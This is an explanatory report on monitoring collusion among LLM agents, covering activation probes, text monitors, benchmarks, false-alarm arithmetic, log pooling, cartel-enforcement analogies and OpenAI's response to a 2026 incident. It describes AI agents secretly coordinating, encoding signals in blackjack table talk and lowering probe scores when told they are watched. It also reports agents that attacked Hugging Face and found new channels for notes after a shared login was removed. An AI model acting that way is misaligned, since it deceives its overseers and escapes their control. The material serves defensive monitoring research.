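Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.1 and −0.1. Peak Suspicion is 2.1 and Deception Split is 2.0. If all four agents colluded and scored 2.0, Peak Suspicion would hardly change, but Deception Split would fall to zero because there would be no honest agents left for comparison.

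Tests with eight agents mostly fit this pattern. The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a colluding group above an honest one (0.5 is no better than guessing). In settings unlike the training data, Sorted Concatenation's AUROC rose from 0.64 with two colluders to 0.74 with four. Deception Split's rose from 0.58 with two to 0.68 with three, then fell to 0.56 with four.

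A monitor rarely knows how many colluders to expect. Mohsin and Rahman therefore adapt a method from disease mapping that tries every size. For a suspected group C and the remaining agents R, it calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score in R) / √(1/|C| + 1/|R|)

and keeps the group with the highest value. For any given size, the best candidates are simply the top scorers, so the monitor needs to check only three groups among four agents. With the scores above, S is 1.27 for one suspect, 2.0 for two and 1.27 for three, so the method correctly names the first two agents.

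The best way to combine the scores depends on the kind of collusion. The highest score over time is the best evidence when an agent colludes rarely but shows clear signs when it does, while the average is better when it colludes constantly and shows only faint signs.

### Committees, sabotage and blackjack

Rose and colleagues tested the method on NARCBench, a benchmark with three parts. In the core part, committees of four agents discuss 50 cases from 17 fields and vote between two options in each. One committee must decide which of two patients receives a liver. Two of its members know that the hospital's largest financial donor favours the patient with the weaker medical claim, and they have instructions to get that patient chosen without mentioning the donor. They agree on their approach in a private channel before the discussion starts.

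Because the colluders did not always follow through, Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 runs in which both voted for their assigned option and their messages showed signs of coordination. They trained the probes on these runs and tested them on fields left out of training. They used the same probes, without retraining, on the other two parts of the benchmark.

The transfer part covers six other kinds of work, including code review, research and journalism. In one, a stock analyst praises a company while a colluding colleague casts doubt on its competitors. Each argument is defensible on its own, so the scenario is close to a plan split into harmless pieces. In the last part, a blackjack player counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a teammate when to bet more. The pair invents a new code before each of 20 games, and another 20 games have no colluders.

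The table shows the AUROC for the four models tested. "Best" is the most successful of the five ways of combining evidence, and "average" is the mean of all five.

| Model | Core, best | Transfer, best | Transfer, average | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
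| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The "best" columns make the method look better than it would be in practice, because someone running a monitor would have to choose one of the five techniques before knowing the results. Activation Alignment had a perfect score for Qwen in blackjack but scored 0.48 on the transfer part. A monitor could use all five and raise an alarm whenever any of them did, but if each had a false alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate could reach 5%. The GPT-OSS transfer figures cover only three of the six kinds of work, because the model refused to collude or failed to do so properly in the others.

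A monitor can also have a high AUROC but be of little practical use. On the transfer part, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false alarm rate. In blackjack, at least one method caught all of them at that rate.

### What a reader could find in the table talk

The blackjack result matters because hidden messages are the case in which reading the text should help least. But how much a text monitor missed depended on what it knew in advance. When Claude Sonnet 5 read the table talk, its performance varied greatly with its instructions:

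| What Claude received | Colluding games flagged, out of 20 | Honest games flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A request to look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| A warning about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| The warning and examples from similar games | 20 | 0 |
| Examples from the committees | 11 | 0 |

The first row is the result that Carissa Cullen, one of the project's leaders, emphasised in the University of Oxford's account. The third row shows that the text contained enough evidence to identify every colluding game. The last row is the fairest comparison with the probes, since they had also learned only from committees. In that row, Claude caught 55% of the colluding games.

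In an early version of the study, Rose and colleagues also compared agents that had read the same message from the card counter. On that message's tokens, the teammate's score averaged 0.29, while honest players averaged −1.41. The researchers suggest that the model represents decoding a signal differently from ordinary reading, but they call the finding preliminary because it comes from 39 hands and one layer.

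The probe might simply have detected the secret instructions, which were in the teammate's context but not in the honest players' contexts. In NARCBench, too, every colluder had secret instructions that the honest agents lacked. Rose and colleagues tried to control for this difference by giving all the agents the same final request, but the secret instructions were still earlier in the colluders' contexts. They also trained a probe to separate two random sets of honest agents, and it failed, as it should have. That result makes a general flaw in the procedure less likely, but it doesn't show whether the main probe detects a secret instruction or a decision to follow it.

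### Three reasons the results look too good

Mohsin and Rahman designed a benchmark to separate these possibilities. It reuses the 50 committee cases. Each committee has three to eight agents, and the number of colluders ranges from one to all but one of the agents. All the agents run Qwen3-14B in the main experiment, which has 2,500 discussions. A second task has 1,476 code reviews.

The first problem, called outcome leakage, is that a monitor examining a committee after the vote can identify successful collusion from the votes alone. A rule that flags any committee in which somebody voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it had no information to use before the vote. For language models that read the discussion, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote.

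Mohsin and Rahman write that the core part of NARCBench has this flaw. In the version of 24 November 2026, Rose and colleagues say they take the activations for the core part from the three rounds of discussion before the vote. If so, the objection no longer applies to that part, but they still use the final responses in the other two parts.

To test for the second problem, the one with secret instructions, Mohsin and Rahman added harmless agents that resemble colluders. Some receive the colluders' instruction and invitation, plus a note that they have decided not to take part, and then refuse in the private channel. Others use a private channel honestly, to compare notes and check that the committee has not overlooked evidence. Other groups openly state a preference or face public pressure to choose the cheaper option.

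A probe trained in the same way as NARCBench's could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46) and was only slightly better at telling them from honest coordinators (0.60). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents:

| Agents | Secret instruction | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders | To collude | 88% |
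| Refusers | To collude, with a note that they have declined | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | To check the evidence together | 76% |
| Ordinary agents | None | 19% |

A new probe, trained on data that included the harmless groups, caught 86% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1% and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the agents' contexts and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in code review and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The shortened contexts were unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of the drop.

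Another test supports the same conclusion without altering any contexts. In some groups, colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the assigned option. The probe still flagged 59% of these groups, compared with 90% of groups in which the colluders acted and 5% of groups with refusers.

The third problem is that the probe's lead over text monitors comes largely from its access to the effects of an instruction that the other monitors don't have access to. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the assigned option in public before the vote, so the discussion contained little for a text monitor to detect. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used every agent's public position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. However, the attempts with no public advocacy mostly failed, and they made up only 19% of successful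 attempts.

Detecting a secret instruction is still useful. For example, a probe might detect the effects of a poisoned tool description. An alarm would also be useful if somebody tried to recruit an agent and it refused to collude, but not if the agents were honestly checking evidence. Misaligned agents that formed their own plan might have no secret instruction for a probe to detect.

### Agents that chose for themselves

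Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations also contain the decision to collude by instructing agents to collude but telling them the choice was theirs. By a loose criterion, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these agents cannot use the instruction to tell those who joined from those who refused, because all of them received it.

This decision probe separated clear joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 in cases it had not seen. On the original colluders and refusers, it still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone, so the activations carry some information about the decision. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best version caught only 45% of attempts, and training on more joiners did not help. It made its worst mistakes on honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement, whatever the agents agree to do.

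Results have been less encouraging when nobody asked the agents to collude. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang designed a setting in which two agents check each other's work, but a bug cuts their messages too short for a proper check. Sometimes the agents approve the work anyway. Rose and colleagues ran this setting with Qwen agents and counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusion. Their five detection methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' written explanations and found the collusion stated in only 2 of the 229 rounds. It is unclear whether the agents colluded on purpose or just used poor judgement.

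Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on episodes that Shi, Zhang and Yang had released. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. The two teams used different records and looked for open statements in different places, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. But neither team found a probe that worked well when agents colluded without being instructed to.

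### A goal trained into the agents

A misaligned agent might have a harmful goal from training that nothing in its context reveals. To imitate this, Mohsin and Rahman trained a version of Qwen3-14B on replies from colluders, after removing the instruction that had prompted those replies. They trained a comparison version on replies from honest coordinators. They then placed both versions on committees to discuss ten cases that were not in the training data, using prompts that didn't mention collusion.

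In a pilot, agents with the trained-in goal voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, while agents running the comparison version or the original model never did. In the main experiment, the probe trained on instructed colluders separated agents with the goal from the comparison agents with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe did so with 0.928. On messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the wrong option, their AUROCs were 0.991 and 0.891, respectively.

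The results were less useful when each probe kept the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate on the original committees:

| Probe | Groups with the trained-in goal flagged | Comparison groups flagged | Groups running the original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructed colluders | 100% | 21% | 28% |
| Trained on free choices | 14% | 0% | 0% |

So the probes detect more than the presence of an instruction, but neither could serve as a monitor here without a new threshold. Mohsin and Rahman also note that the colluders' replies may have left traces of something besides the goal in the model, such as a manner of speaking, and that the probes might respond to those. The agents voted openly for the wrong option, so the test gives little evidence about whether the probes would detect an agent that hides its goal for a long time.

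A separate experiment supports the idea that the model uses what the probe measures. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the probe's direction from the activations of agents instructed to collude, their success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. But adding the probe's direction to the activations of agents that had refused to collude did not make them do so.

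### Twenty colluding groups and 999 false alarms

Mohsin and Rahman also reanalysed NARCBench's data and reproduced the perfect separation on the core part. On the transfer part, the best methods had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85, but they caught only 17% to 23% of colluding groups at a false alarm rate of 1%. This is lower than the 38% that Rose and colleagues report for Llama.

Both figures are rough because each part of the benchmark has at most 50 honest runs, and the transfer part has only 36. One false alarm in 36 runs is a rate of 2.8%. Even if a monitor raised none in those runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

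Suppose that the figures are right and a company monitors 100,000 groups of agents, of which 100 are colluding. With a recall of 20%, the monitor catches 20 of them. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest groups. In general, if a share p of groups collude, and the monitor has recall r and false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

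Here that is 20 out of 1,019, or about 2%. If people could investigate 50 alarms a week, roughly the number of transcripts that human reviewers at Anthropic received, they would need about 20 weeks to investigate all 1,019.

Better recall would not help much. A monitor that caught all 100 colluding groups would still raise 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be real. At a recall of 20%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.02%, or one honest group in 5,000, for half the alarms to be real. A benchmark with a few dozen honest runs is too small to show that a monitor meets that standard.

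Observing each group repeatedly could help much more. Suppose the monitor examines ten conversations from each group and raises an alarm only if it flags at least three of them. If its errors are independent and the colluders collude every time, it would catch about 32 of the 100 colluding groups and wrongly flag about 11 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be real. Rose and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which the monitor keeps gathering evidence until it has enough to stop, but they leave large-scale tests for later.

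Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest group whose work resembles collusion will probably look suspicious every time. False alarm rates also change with the setting. When Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on one task and used it on the other, the actual rate was 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At 4%, the rule requiring three flags in ten would produce about 620 false alarms instead of 11. A company could use ordinary work to set a new threshold for each task, if it can be confident that the work is honest.

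Agents' scores can also shift when they know about the monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was examining their activations, recall fell from 87% to 71%, and when they also told the colluders to avoid detection, it fell to 55%. False alarms almost disappeared at the same time because all the agents' scores had dropped. Setting a new threshold recovered much of the lost recall. Nobody in these experiments trained agents to evade the probes, which would be a harder test.

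### Who can look inside

The method requires recording the activations of every agent in the group while it works. The University of Oxford notes that developers can do this for their own models, as can anyone who runs a model with publicly available weights. A company that rents a closed model cannot, although the model's provider could run the probes for it. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could in principle have probed them. The outside investigators could not have probed the internal research model because they were unable to run it.

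The method fails when agents belong to different organisations, because no organisation can see inside the others' models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing platform where competing suppliers' agents submit bids. If some of the agents secretly agree on who will win each round, the platform's operator sees only a series of reasonable bids. A supplier can probe its own agent, but it can't compare the result with its competitors' agents, and it may not want to expose an arrangement that makes it money.

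Sharing activations could reveal confidential material from an agent's context, and different models' activations are not directly comparable. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model in their main tests. When they tried a Qwen probe on a larger GPT-OSS model, they had to cut Qwen's 5,120 activations to 2,880 to make the lists the same length, and they treat the result as exploratory. Suppliers could instead exchange only their agents' scores, but each would have to trust a competitor's calculations. An overseer that doesn't trust the scores has to look for collusion in the agents' visible behavior.

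## How could the records of many agents be examined together?

Records that mean little on their own can mean a good deal together. Suppose that one group of agents in 1,000 is colluding, and that a monitor finds something mildly odd in one agent's record, which is 1.5 times as likely if the group is colluding as if it is honest. The probability of collusion rises from 0.1% to about 0.15%, and nobody would investigate on that basis. But if ten records each contain an oddity of this strength, independently of one another, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5:

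odds of collusion = (1 / 999) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.058.

That is a probability of about 5.5%, or one group in 18. Seventeen such records would bring it to about 50%.

The gain from combining the records depends on how independent the oddities are. If all ten have the same cause, such as a strange web page that every agent has read, they provide little more evidence than one would.

### Evidence that no single record contains

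Adding up scores for individual records fails to detect collusion when each record is equally likely with or without it. Such a record doesn't change the odds of collusion, so adding more of them doesn't help. There may still be evidence in how the records relate to one another.

Suppose the four purchasing agents each choose one of four suppliers every morning, and that over a year each agent uses all four equally often. They will all pick the same supplier on one morning in 64 if they choose independently, and every morning if they have agreed on a supplier for each day. Any one agent's ledger looks the same in both cases. But an auditor who compares the ledgers and sees a match can multiply the odds of collusion by 64, which raises a probability of 0.1% to 6%. A second match raises it to 80%.

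In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for auctions in which the seller receives the highest bid. If two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently, but only 1/2 when their bids always match. The seller loses a quarter of its revenue, although each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases. A test that uses only one bidder's history will therefore flag colluders exactly as often as it flags honest bidders, however long the history is.

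In simulations with two colluders among eight bidders, tests of single bidders caught the colluders no more often than they raised false alarms, which was 5% of the time. Tests that compared pairs of bidders could catch the colluders every time, given enough data. The proof assumes that the colluders coordinate afresh in each round. A common signal that persists from one round to the next can leave a pattern in a single bidder's record.

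### Monitors that read a growing history

A monitor can read the contents of many messages together if it receives everything that has happened so far, not just the latest message. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on 582 harmful transcripts, in which a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. They also used a version of the harmful transcripts with unrelated requests mixed in.

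They allowed each monitor a false alarm rate of up to 10%. They also checked whether its first flag came at a useful time, meaning after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had completed the user's goal. The results below are for monitors that ran on a Gemma model, with the best threshold for each column:

| What the monitor judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag at a useful time |
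|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, by itself | 78% | 33% |
| All the requests so far, taken together | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the history | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations picked from the history by a separate model call | 93% | 50% |

The history helped the monitors catch more attacks, but many flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless themselves. Monitors also flagged harmful requests that the agent was about to refuse. On most of the models tested, even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused the first harmful step.

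Whether a monitor judges requests or actions can matter as much as how much it reads. When the harmful instruction came from a compromised tool rather than the user, the monitor that judged the requests together did no better than chance, while the one that judged the agent's actions caught 99.7% of these cases.

If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful and the false alarm rate were 10%, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. The data are also all synthetic, because a single Gemma model wrote the agents' replies and simulated their tools.

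A monitor that rereads the whole history after every message reads about 36 times as much text, over a transcript of 72 equally long messages, as one that reads each message once. If ten such transcripts were merged into one timeline, a single monitor rereading it after every message would read about ten times as much as ten separate monitors that each reread their own transcript.

Pramod and colleagues tested only single agents, but they explain how the method could extend to several. A company that runs all the agents can sort their messages by time and treat them as one transcript. If one agent delegated the work, that agent's record is the easiest place to look, since it contains every piece. Checking only one record doesn't work when agents share a plan without a coordinator.

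Giving a monitor more history is not always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that only saw more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

### Summaries of summaries

The full records of the 700 agents that joined the July attack were too long for any model to read at once. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic deals with a similar problem. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can start with the overall pattern and work down to the details.

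Anthropic developed the method to monitor the use of Claude's ability to operate a computer, which it launched in October 2024. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or someone defrauding advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer can't tell which from a single click but might be able to after seeing thousands of them.

This takes much less computation than rereading a growing history, because the model reads each interaction once and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of interactions. Sumers and colleagues call it early research. They designed it to find misuse by people, so a company could not judge from its recall and false alarm rate for that purpose how well it finds collusion between agents.

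Summaries can also discard the detail that connects the records. If four summaries each read "made a routine purchase of office supplies", nobody reading them can tell that the purchases came from one supplier and total $3,600. Keeping the same few facts with each summary, such as names, accounts and amounts, would reduce this risk, but someone still has to decide which facts to keep.

### Why activity counts can mislead

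Ignoring the contents and studying only who was active where and when would take even less work. Murtuza (2026) tried this in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* with the public records of the German wiki, which include 14,591 edits.

After a mistake in the analysis was corrected, edits made close together on the same page tended to come from the same agent. The first analysis had seemed to show the reverse, strong coordination between agents, with a probability of about 1 in 2,000 that chance alone would produce it. But the program had compared only edits by different agents, so all 2,286,667 pairs in the sample counted as contact between agents before the test began.

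Murtuza nevertheless classified 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of those analysed, as messages between agents. An initial search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33. Murtuza found the rest after reading samples of the text and learning the agents' own vocabulary, including "relay" and "cohort". A monitor that relied on the timing of edits would have found no sign of this coordination.

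### Comparing a team with the best it could do

If overseers can express a team's goal as a number, they can measure whether some members are doing well at the expense of the rest. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built an audit around this idea in *Colosseum*, where agents transfer hospital patients, share out software jobs or schedule meetings.

The audit calculates each agent's regret, which is how much more reward the agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. It then compares a suspected group, called the coalition, with the other agents:

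coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the coalition.

If two suspects have an average regret of 0.1 and the others have 0.4, the coalition advantage is 0.3. Separately, GPT-5.4 reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared their team with one that had only a public channel. They did this with 19 models, in some runs also telling the pair to maximise their own combined reward:

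| Instructions to the pair | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first row as a sign of hidden collusion without prompting. The count is weak evidence for that because it includes even the smallest increases. Nineteen coin tosses produce at least 11 heads about a third of the time, but 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the instruction is much more convincing.

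Agents' actions often didn't match their messages. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then chose cooperative actions, and across the 19 models the action and message measures had a weak negative correlation. A monitor that used only actions or only messages would miss cases that the other could reveal.

The experiments cost about $2,000 in total. The audit measures the size of an effect in a group the researchers have already chosen, so it does not produce a recall or false alarm rate. Someone who ran it on an unfamiliar team would first need to know which agents to suspect. The monitor built by Mohsin and Rahman is meant to identify those agents itself.

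Colosseum is perhaps most useful for deciding which agents to watch. In the hospital task, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably if they included the agent that handed out shared supplies, so that agent deserves closer monitoring than the rest. Nakamura and colleagues also found that reading the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion.

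### Detection across organisations

A company that hosts agents from many organisations sees their messages, tool calls and timing, but not their activations or private instructions. Ghanem designed a detector for this situation. It combines five signals:

- whether what an agent writes is statistically related to who later benefits
- whether the outcomes depend on which agent is which, when honest agents would be interchangeable
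- whether the wording differs from ordinary messages in the same setting
- whether messages or actions follow an unusual rhythm
- whether agents call their tools in unusual patterns.

The detector combines these into one score and sets its threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of runs known to be honest exceed it. Setting the 0.1% threshold would take about a thousand honest runs. It works on stored logs, so it does not slow the agents down, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of runs.

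The detector is so far only a design, and its recall has not been measured. Ghanem labels the figures in the results tables, including the near-perfect scores, as illustrative placeholders to be replaced once the experiments have been run, so they can't be cited as findings.

The theoretical limit in the paper does not depend on those figures. It uses the same inequality that limits what Simmons's warden can learn from prisoners' letters, and Ghanem extends it to a monitor that sees only part of the traffic. If the monitor sees a share ρ of the colluders' messages, then

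recall − false alarm rate ≤ √(ρD / 2).

With D = 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points for a monitor that sees everything and 5 points for one that sees a quarter. Organisations that keep most of their logs private therefore limit what any detector can do.

### Honest copies also act alike

The main objection is that honest agents built on one model also behave alike. In the supplier example, a match multiplied the odds of collusion by 64 because independent agents rarely match. If honest copies would all choose the same supplier on half of all mornings, a match only doubles the odds, and two matches raise the probability of collusion to 0.4% instead of 80%.

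Xu and colleagues measured how similarly such agents behave. They gave 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts each and had the resulting 60 agents bid in 200 rounds of an auction. They then removed the part of each bid that public information could explain and correlated what was left. The average correlation was 0.053 between agents running the same model and 0.0001 between agents running different models.

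A correlation of 0.053 is small, and honest bidders in a real market can be far more alike. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids by 39 bidders for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Keeping false alarms at 5% would mean ignoring any correlation below a cut-off of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how they cleaned the data. Even the lower cut-off is more than nine times the correlation they found between copies of a model. Collecting more data would not lower it, because the bidders really do resemble one another, and some may legally belong to the same operator.

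An auditor can respond by subtracting more of what the agents have in common. Xu and colleagues found a correlation between copies of 0.110 when they controlled for two features of each order, and 0.053 when they controlled for all six and their combinations. About half of the apparent link therefore came from the copies responding to the same facts. An auditor who lacks those facts will suspect too many honest agents.

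Overseers can also compare the suspected agents with honest copies that have no way to communicate, much as Nakamura and colleagues compare teams with and without a private channel. Both groups run the same model, so the comparison accounts for much of the similarity that agents would show without coordinating. Overseers must be able to rerun the task under similar conditions, which is easier for a company studying its own agents than for a regulator studying a market.

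Using a mixture of models should also help, but agents that differ in training can still come to rely on the same false record. Reid and colleagues give an example from AI Village, a public experiment. An OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude model created an empty file for it. Four agents from different companies then spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly corrected them.

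Reading agents' messages might show whether they agreed to act together or did so by coincidence, but Kaushik and colleagues conclude that tests should also check whether monitors routinely flag legitimate collaboration.

Xu and colleagues propose counting the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to establish intent. When they grouped 40 bidding identities by operator, they found only 23 operators, and a standard measure of market concentration rose to about 3.5 times its previous value. The same approach would work for the four payments. The company could apply the $1,000 limit to the combined payments that all instances of a model make to the same supplier. This would catch the $3,600 whether the agents had conspired or had only reasoned in the same way. It seems the best answer to the objection when someone can calculate the total harm, but it offers little protection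 against harms that nobody has thought to count.

### Who owns the logs

How far anyone can pool records depends on who controls them. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations that have accepted common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. One organisation can combine all its logs. Participants under common rules can agree to share some of theirs, but on the open internet nobody has the authority to demand logs.

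Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations with common rules each keep a signed record of what their agents did. A shared identity system would connect the records, and a shared log would show whether anybody had altered them. A signature shows that an organisation stands by its account of an action but doesn't prove that the action took place.

Because a company may profit when its agent colludes, Reid and colleagues want the common rules to make sharing compulsory.

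Pooled logs can help a cartel. Idowu and colleagues note that firms can use detailed market data to check whether their partners are keeping to an agreement, so competition authorities sometimes restrict publication of such data. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made the companies stop announcing price increases that they were not bound to carry out. It would be safer to give agents' bids and reasoning to the platform's operator or a regulator than to the other bidders.

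Logs also contain customers' data, which the organisation that collected it may have no right to pass on. Cryptographic methods can sometimes prove a relevant fact without exposing the rest of the data, such as that a buyer has enough money without revealing the balance. Organisations can also share patterns found in their records instead of the records themselves. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection this way without sharing customer data. The trial concerned ordinary fraud, but it shows competitors will sometimes cooperate on monitoring if they can keep their records private.

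Summaries written by a model are not a safe substitute for such methods. Reid and colleagues cite a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information at a rate of about 40%, despite instructions to protect it.

### Designs that leave a trail

Developers can also arrange the work so that links between agents are easier to see, or so that agents have fewer ways to make them. There are some tests of these measures, mostly in simulations:

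| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Messages in a fixed format | Tested: stopped a hidden leak in one routing task |
| A named safety lead in each team | Tested: improved results in simulated teams |
| Reading private channels and checking claims | Tested: reduced collusion in Colosseum |
| Penalties for charging high prices | Tested: reduced collusion between simple pricing programs in a simulation |
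| Removing a shared login | Tried at OpenAI: agents had a new channel within days |
| An identity and a named owner for each agent | Proposed, using existing technology |
| Signed logs across organisations | Proposed |
| Rewards for agents that report collusion | Proposed |

A *structured handoff* is a form with set fields that one agent fills in for another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. If the request is an ordinary sentence, the booking agent may guess the departure airport and ticket class, but if it is a form with those fields empty, the agent stops and asks. Reid and colleagues recommend such forms mainly to prevent mistakes, but they also help monitors. A program can easily add up the amounts in 10,000 forms, but if the requests were ordinary messages, it would have to interpret each one first.

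*Separating shared resources* removes places where agents can leave messages for one another. The July agents made contact through a software store they all used. Each test run could have its own copy of the store, or a read-only version.

Blocking one way for agents to leave each other notes may not be enough. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work after the store failed in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave notes. They could still change something in the store that other agents could see.

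*Giving each agent its own identity* makes it possible to connect its actions across logs. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for every instance, not just every model, linked to a named person responsible for it. Agents should not share accounts or borrow a user's login. A lasting identity would also let a detector add up weak evidence about an agent over many sessions.

Identities help only if somebody logs what each agent did and received. Reid and colleagues recommend recording the whole chain, including messages, tool calls and intermediate results. They also suggest testing human reviewers by slipping known failures into their normal work and counting how many they catch. A company could do the same with planted examples of collusion to measure the recall of its whole process, not only of its software.

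### What cartel enforcement offers

Idowu and colleagues ask how much of governments' long experience with people who collude applies to AI agents. The best-tested method is the audit. Authorities use statistical screens to look for suspicious bidding patterns in public contracts, such as firms that seem to take turns winning. Researchers have trained these screens on known cartels and used them successfully in other countries. Some screens still work when only a few bidders collude.

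These results are encouraging because the screens need only the bids, not the bidders' private thoughts. But the screens' designers could learn from many proven cartels, whereas investigators of AI agents have very few comparable cases, and two of the largest involved OpenAI's models.

Leniency for those who confess is harder to apply to AI agents, because they may not care about it. Idowu and colleagues also suggest adding agents solely to look for and report collusion. If such an agent ran the same kind of model as the others, it would be an untrusted monitor, so a report of collusion from it would be more informative than the absence of one.

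Idowu and colleagues suggest that a platform could sanction an agent in stages, first confining it to small transactions, then suspending it, and finally banning it. They cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high. When the researchers penalised programs for charging more than the market average, collusion fell as the penalty increased, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

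The programs in that simulation learned from the penalty, which directly lowered the score they were trying to maximise. A language model that is no longer being trained does not learn from penalties like this, although it may respond to a warning in its instructions. The penalty also applied to high prices, which are easy to measure. To punish most other kinds of collusion, a platform would first need to detect them and decide which agents were responsible.

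Rules can also make collusion harder to maintain, even if no one detects it. In an open auction, bidders can signal to one another and quickly punish anyone who breaks an agreement. Sealed bids let a colluding bidder undercut the others before they find out. This works well when colluders have reasons to cheat one another, but agents that share a goal might have none.

### One owner for alerts

A pooled record is of little use if nobody has to act on what it reveals. In 2026, different people at OpenAI each had some of the warning signs, and none of them had clear responsibility for putting the signs together. OpenAI published a plan to fix this, along with changes to its security, monitoring and training. Some parts are in force, while others are still in development:

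| Part of the plan | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stricter limits on network access | Being introduced |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and tests of leading models | In use, with more coverage to come |
| Staff on call at all hours for the most severe alerts | In use |
| A pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Expected of staff |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody responds | In development |
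| Tools to halt all tests of one type | In development |
| Rules for when coordination between agents requires escalation | In development |
| Named teams with the power to pause work | To be defined |

Under the rule about pausing, staff paged by the monitors must stop the activity unless they can establish conclusively that the alert is false. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. A rule like this could have shortened that to about half an hour. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of chain-of-thought monitoring, and the alerts in June and July came from security tools, so the rule would have to cover those alerts too.

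Such a rule makes false alarms more disruptive. If the monitors checked 100,000 runs a month and wrongly paged staff about 0.1% of them, staff would get 100 false pages. Investigating these would take 50 hours at half an hour each, and every unresolved page would interrupt an experiment. Staff would then have a reason to raise the alert threshold, and weak signs of coordination would probably be among the first to fall below it.

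The planned escalation rules would treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate test runs, as a possible sign of misalignment. This corrects one of the errors made in June, but the rules apply only after someone notices the coordination. The monitors that OpenAI describes check reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity for signs such as deception and sabotage. The plan does not mention comparing the records of different agents, so it would work best against agents whose own records reveal what they are doing, as they did in July.
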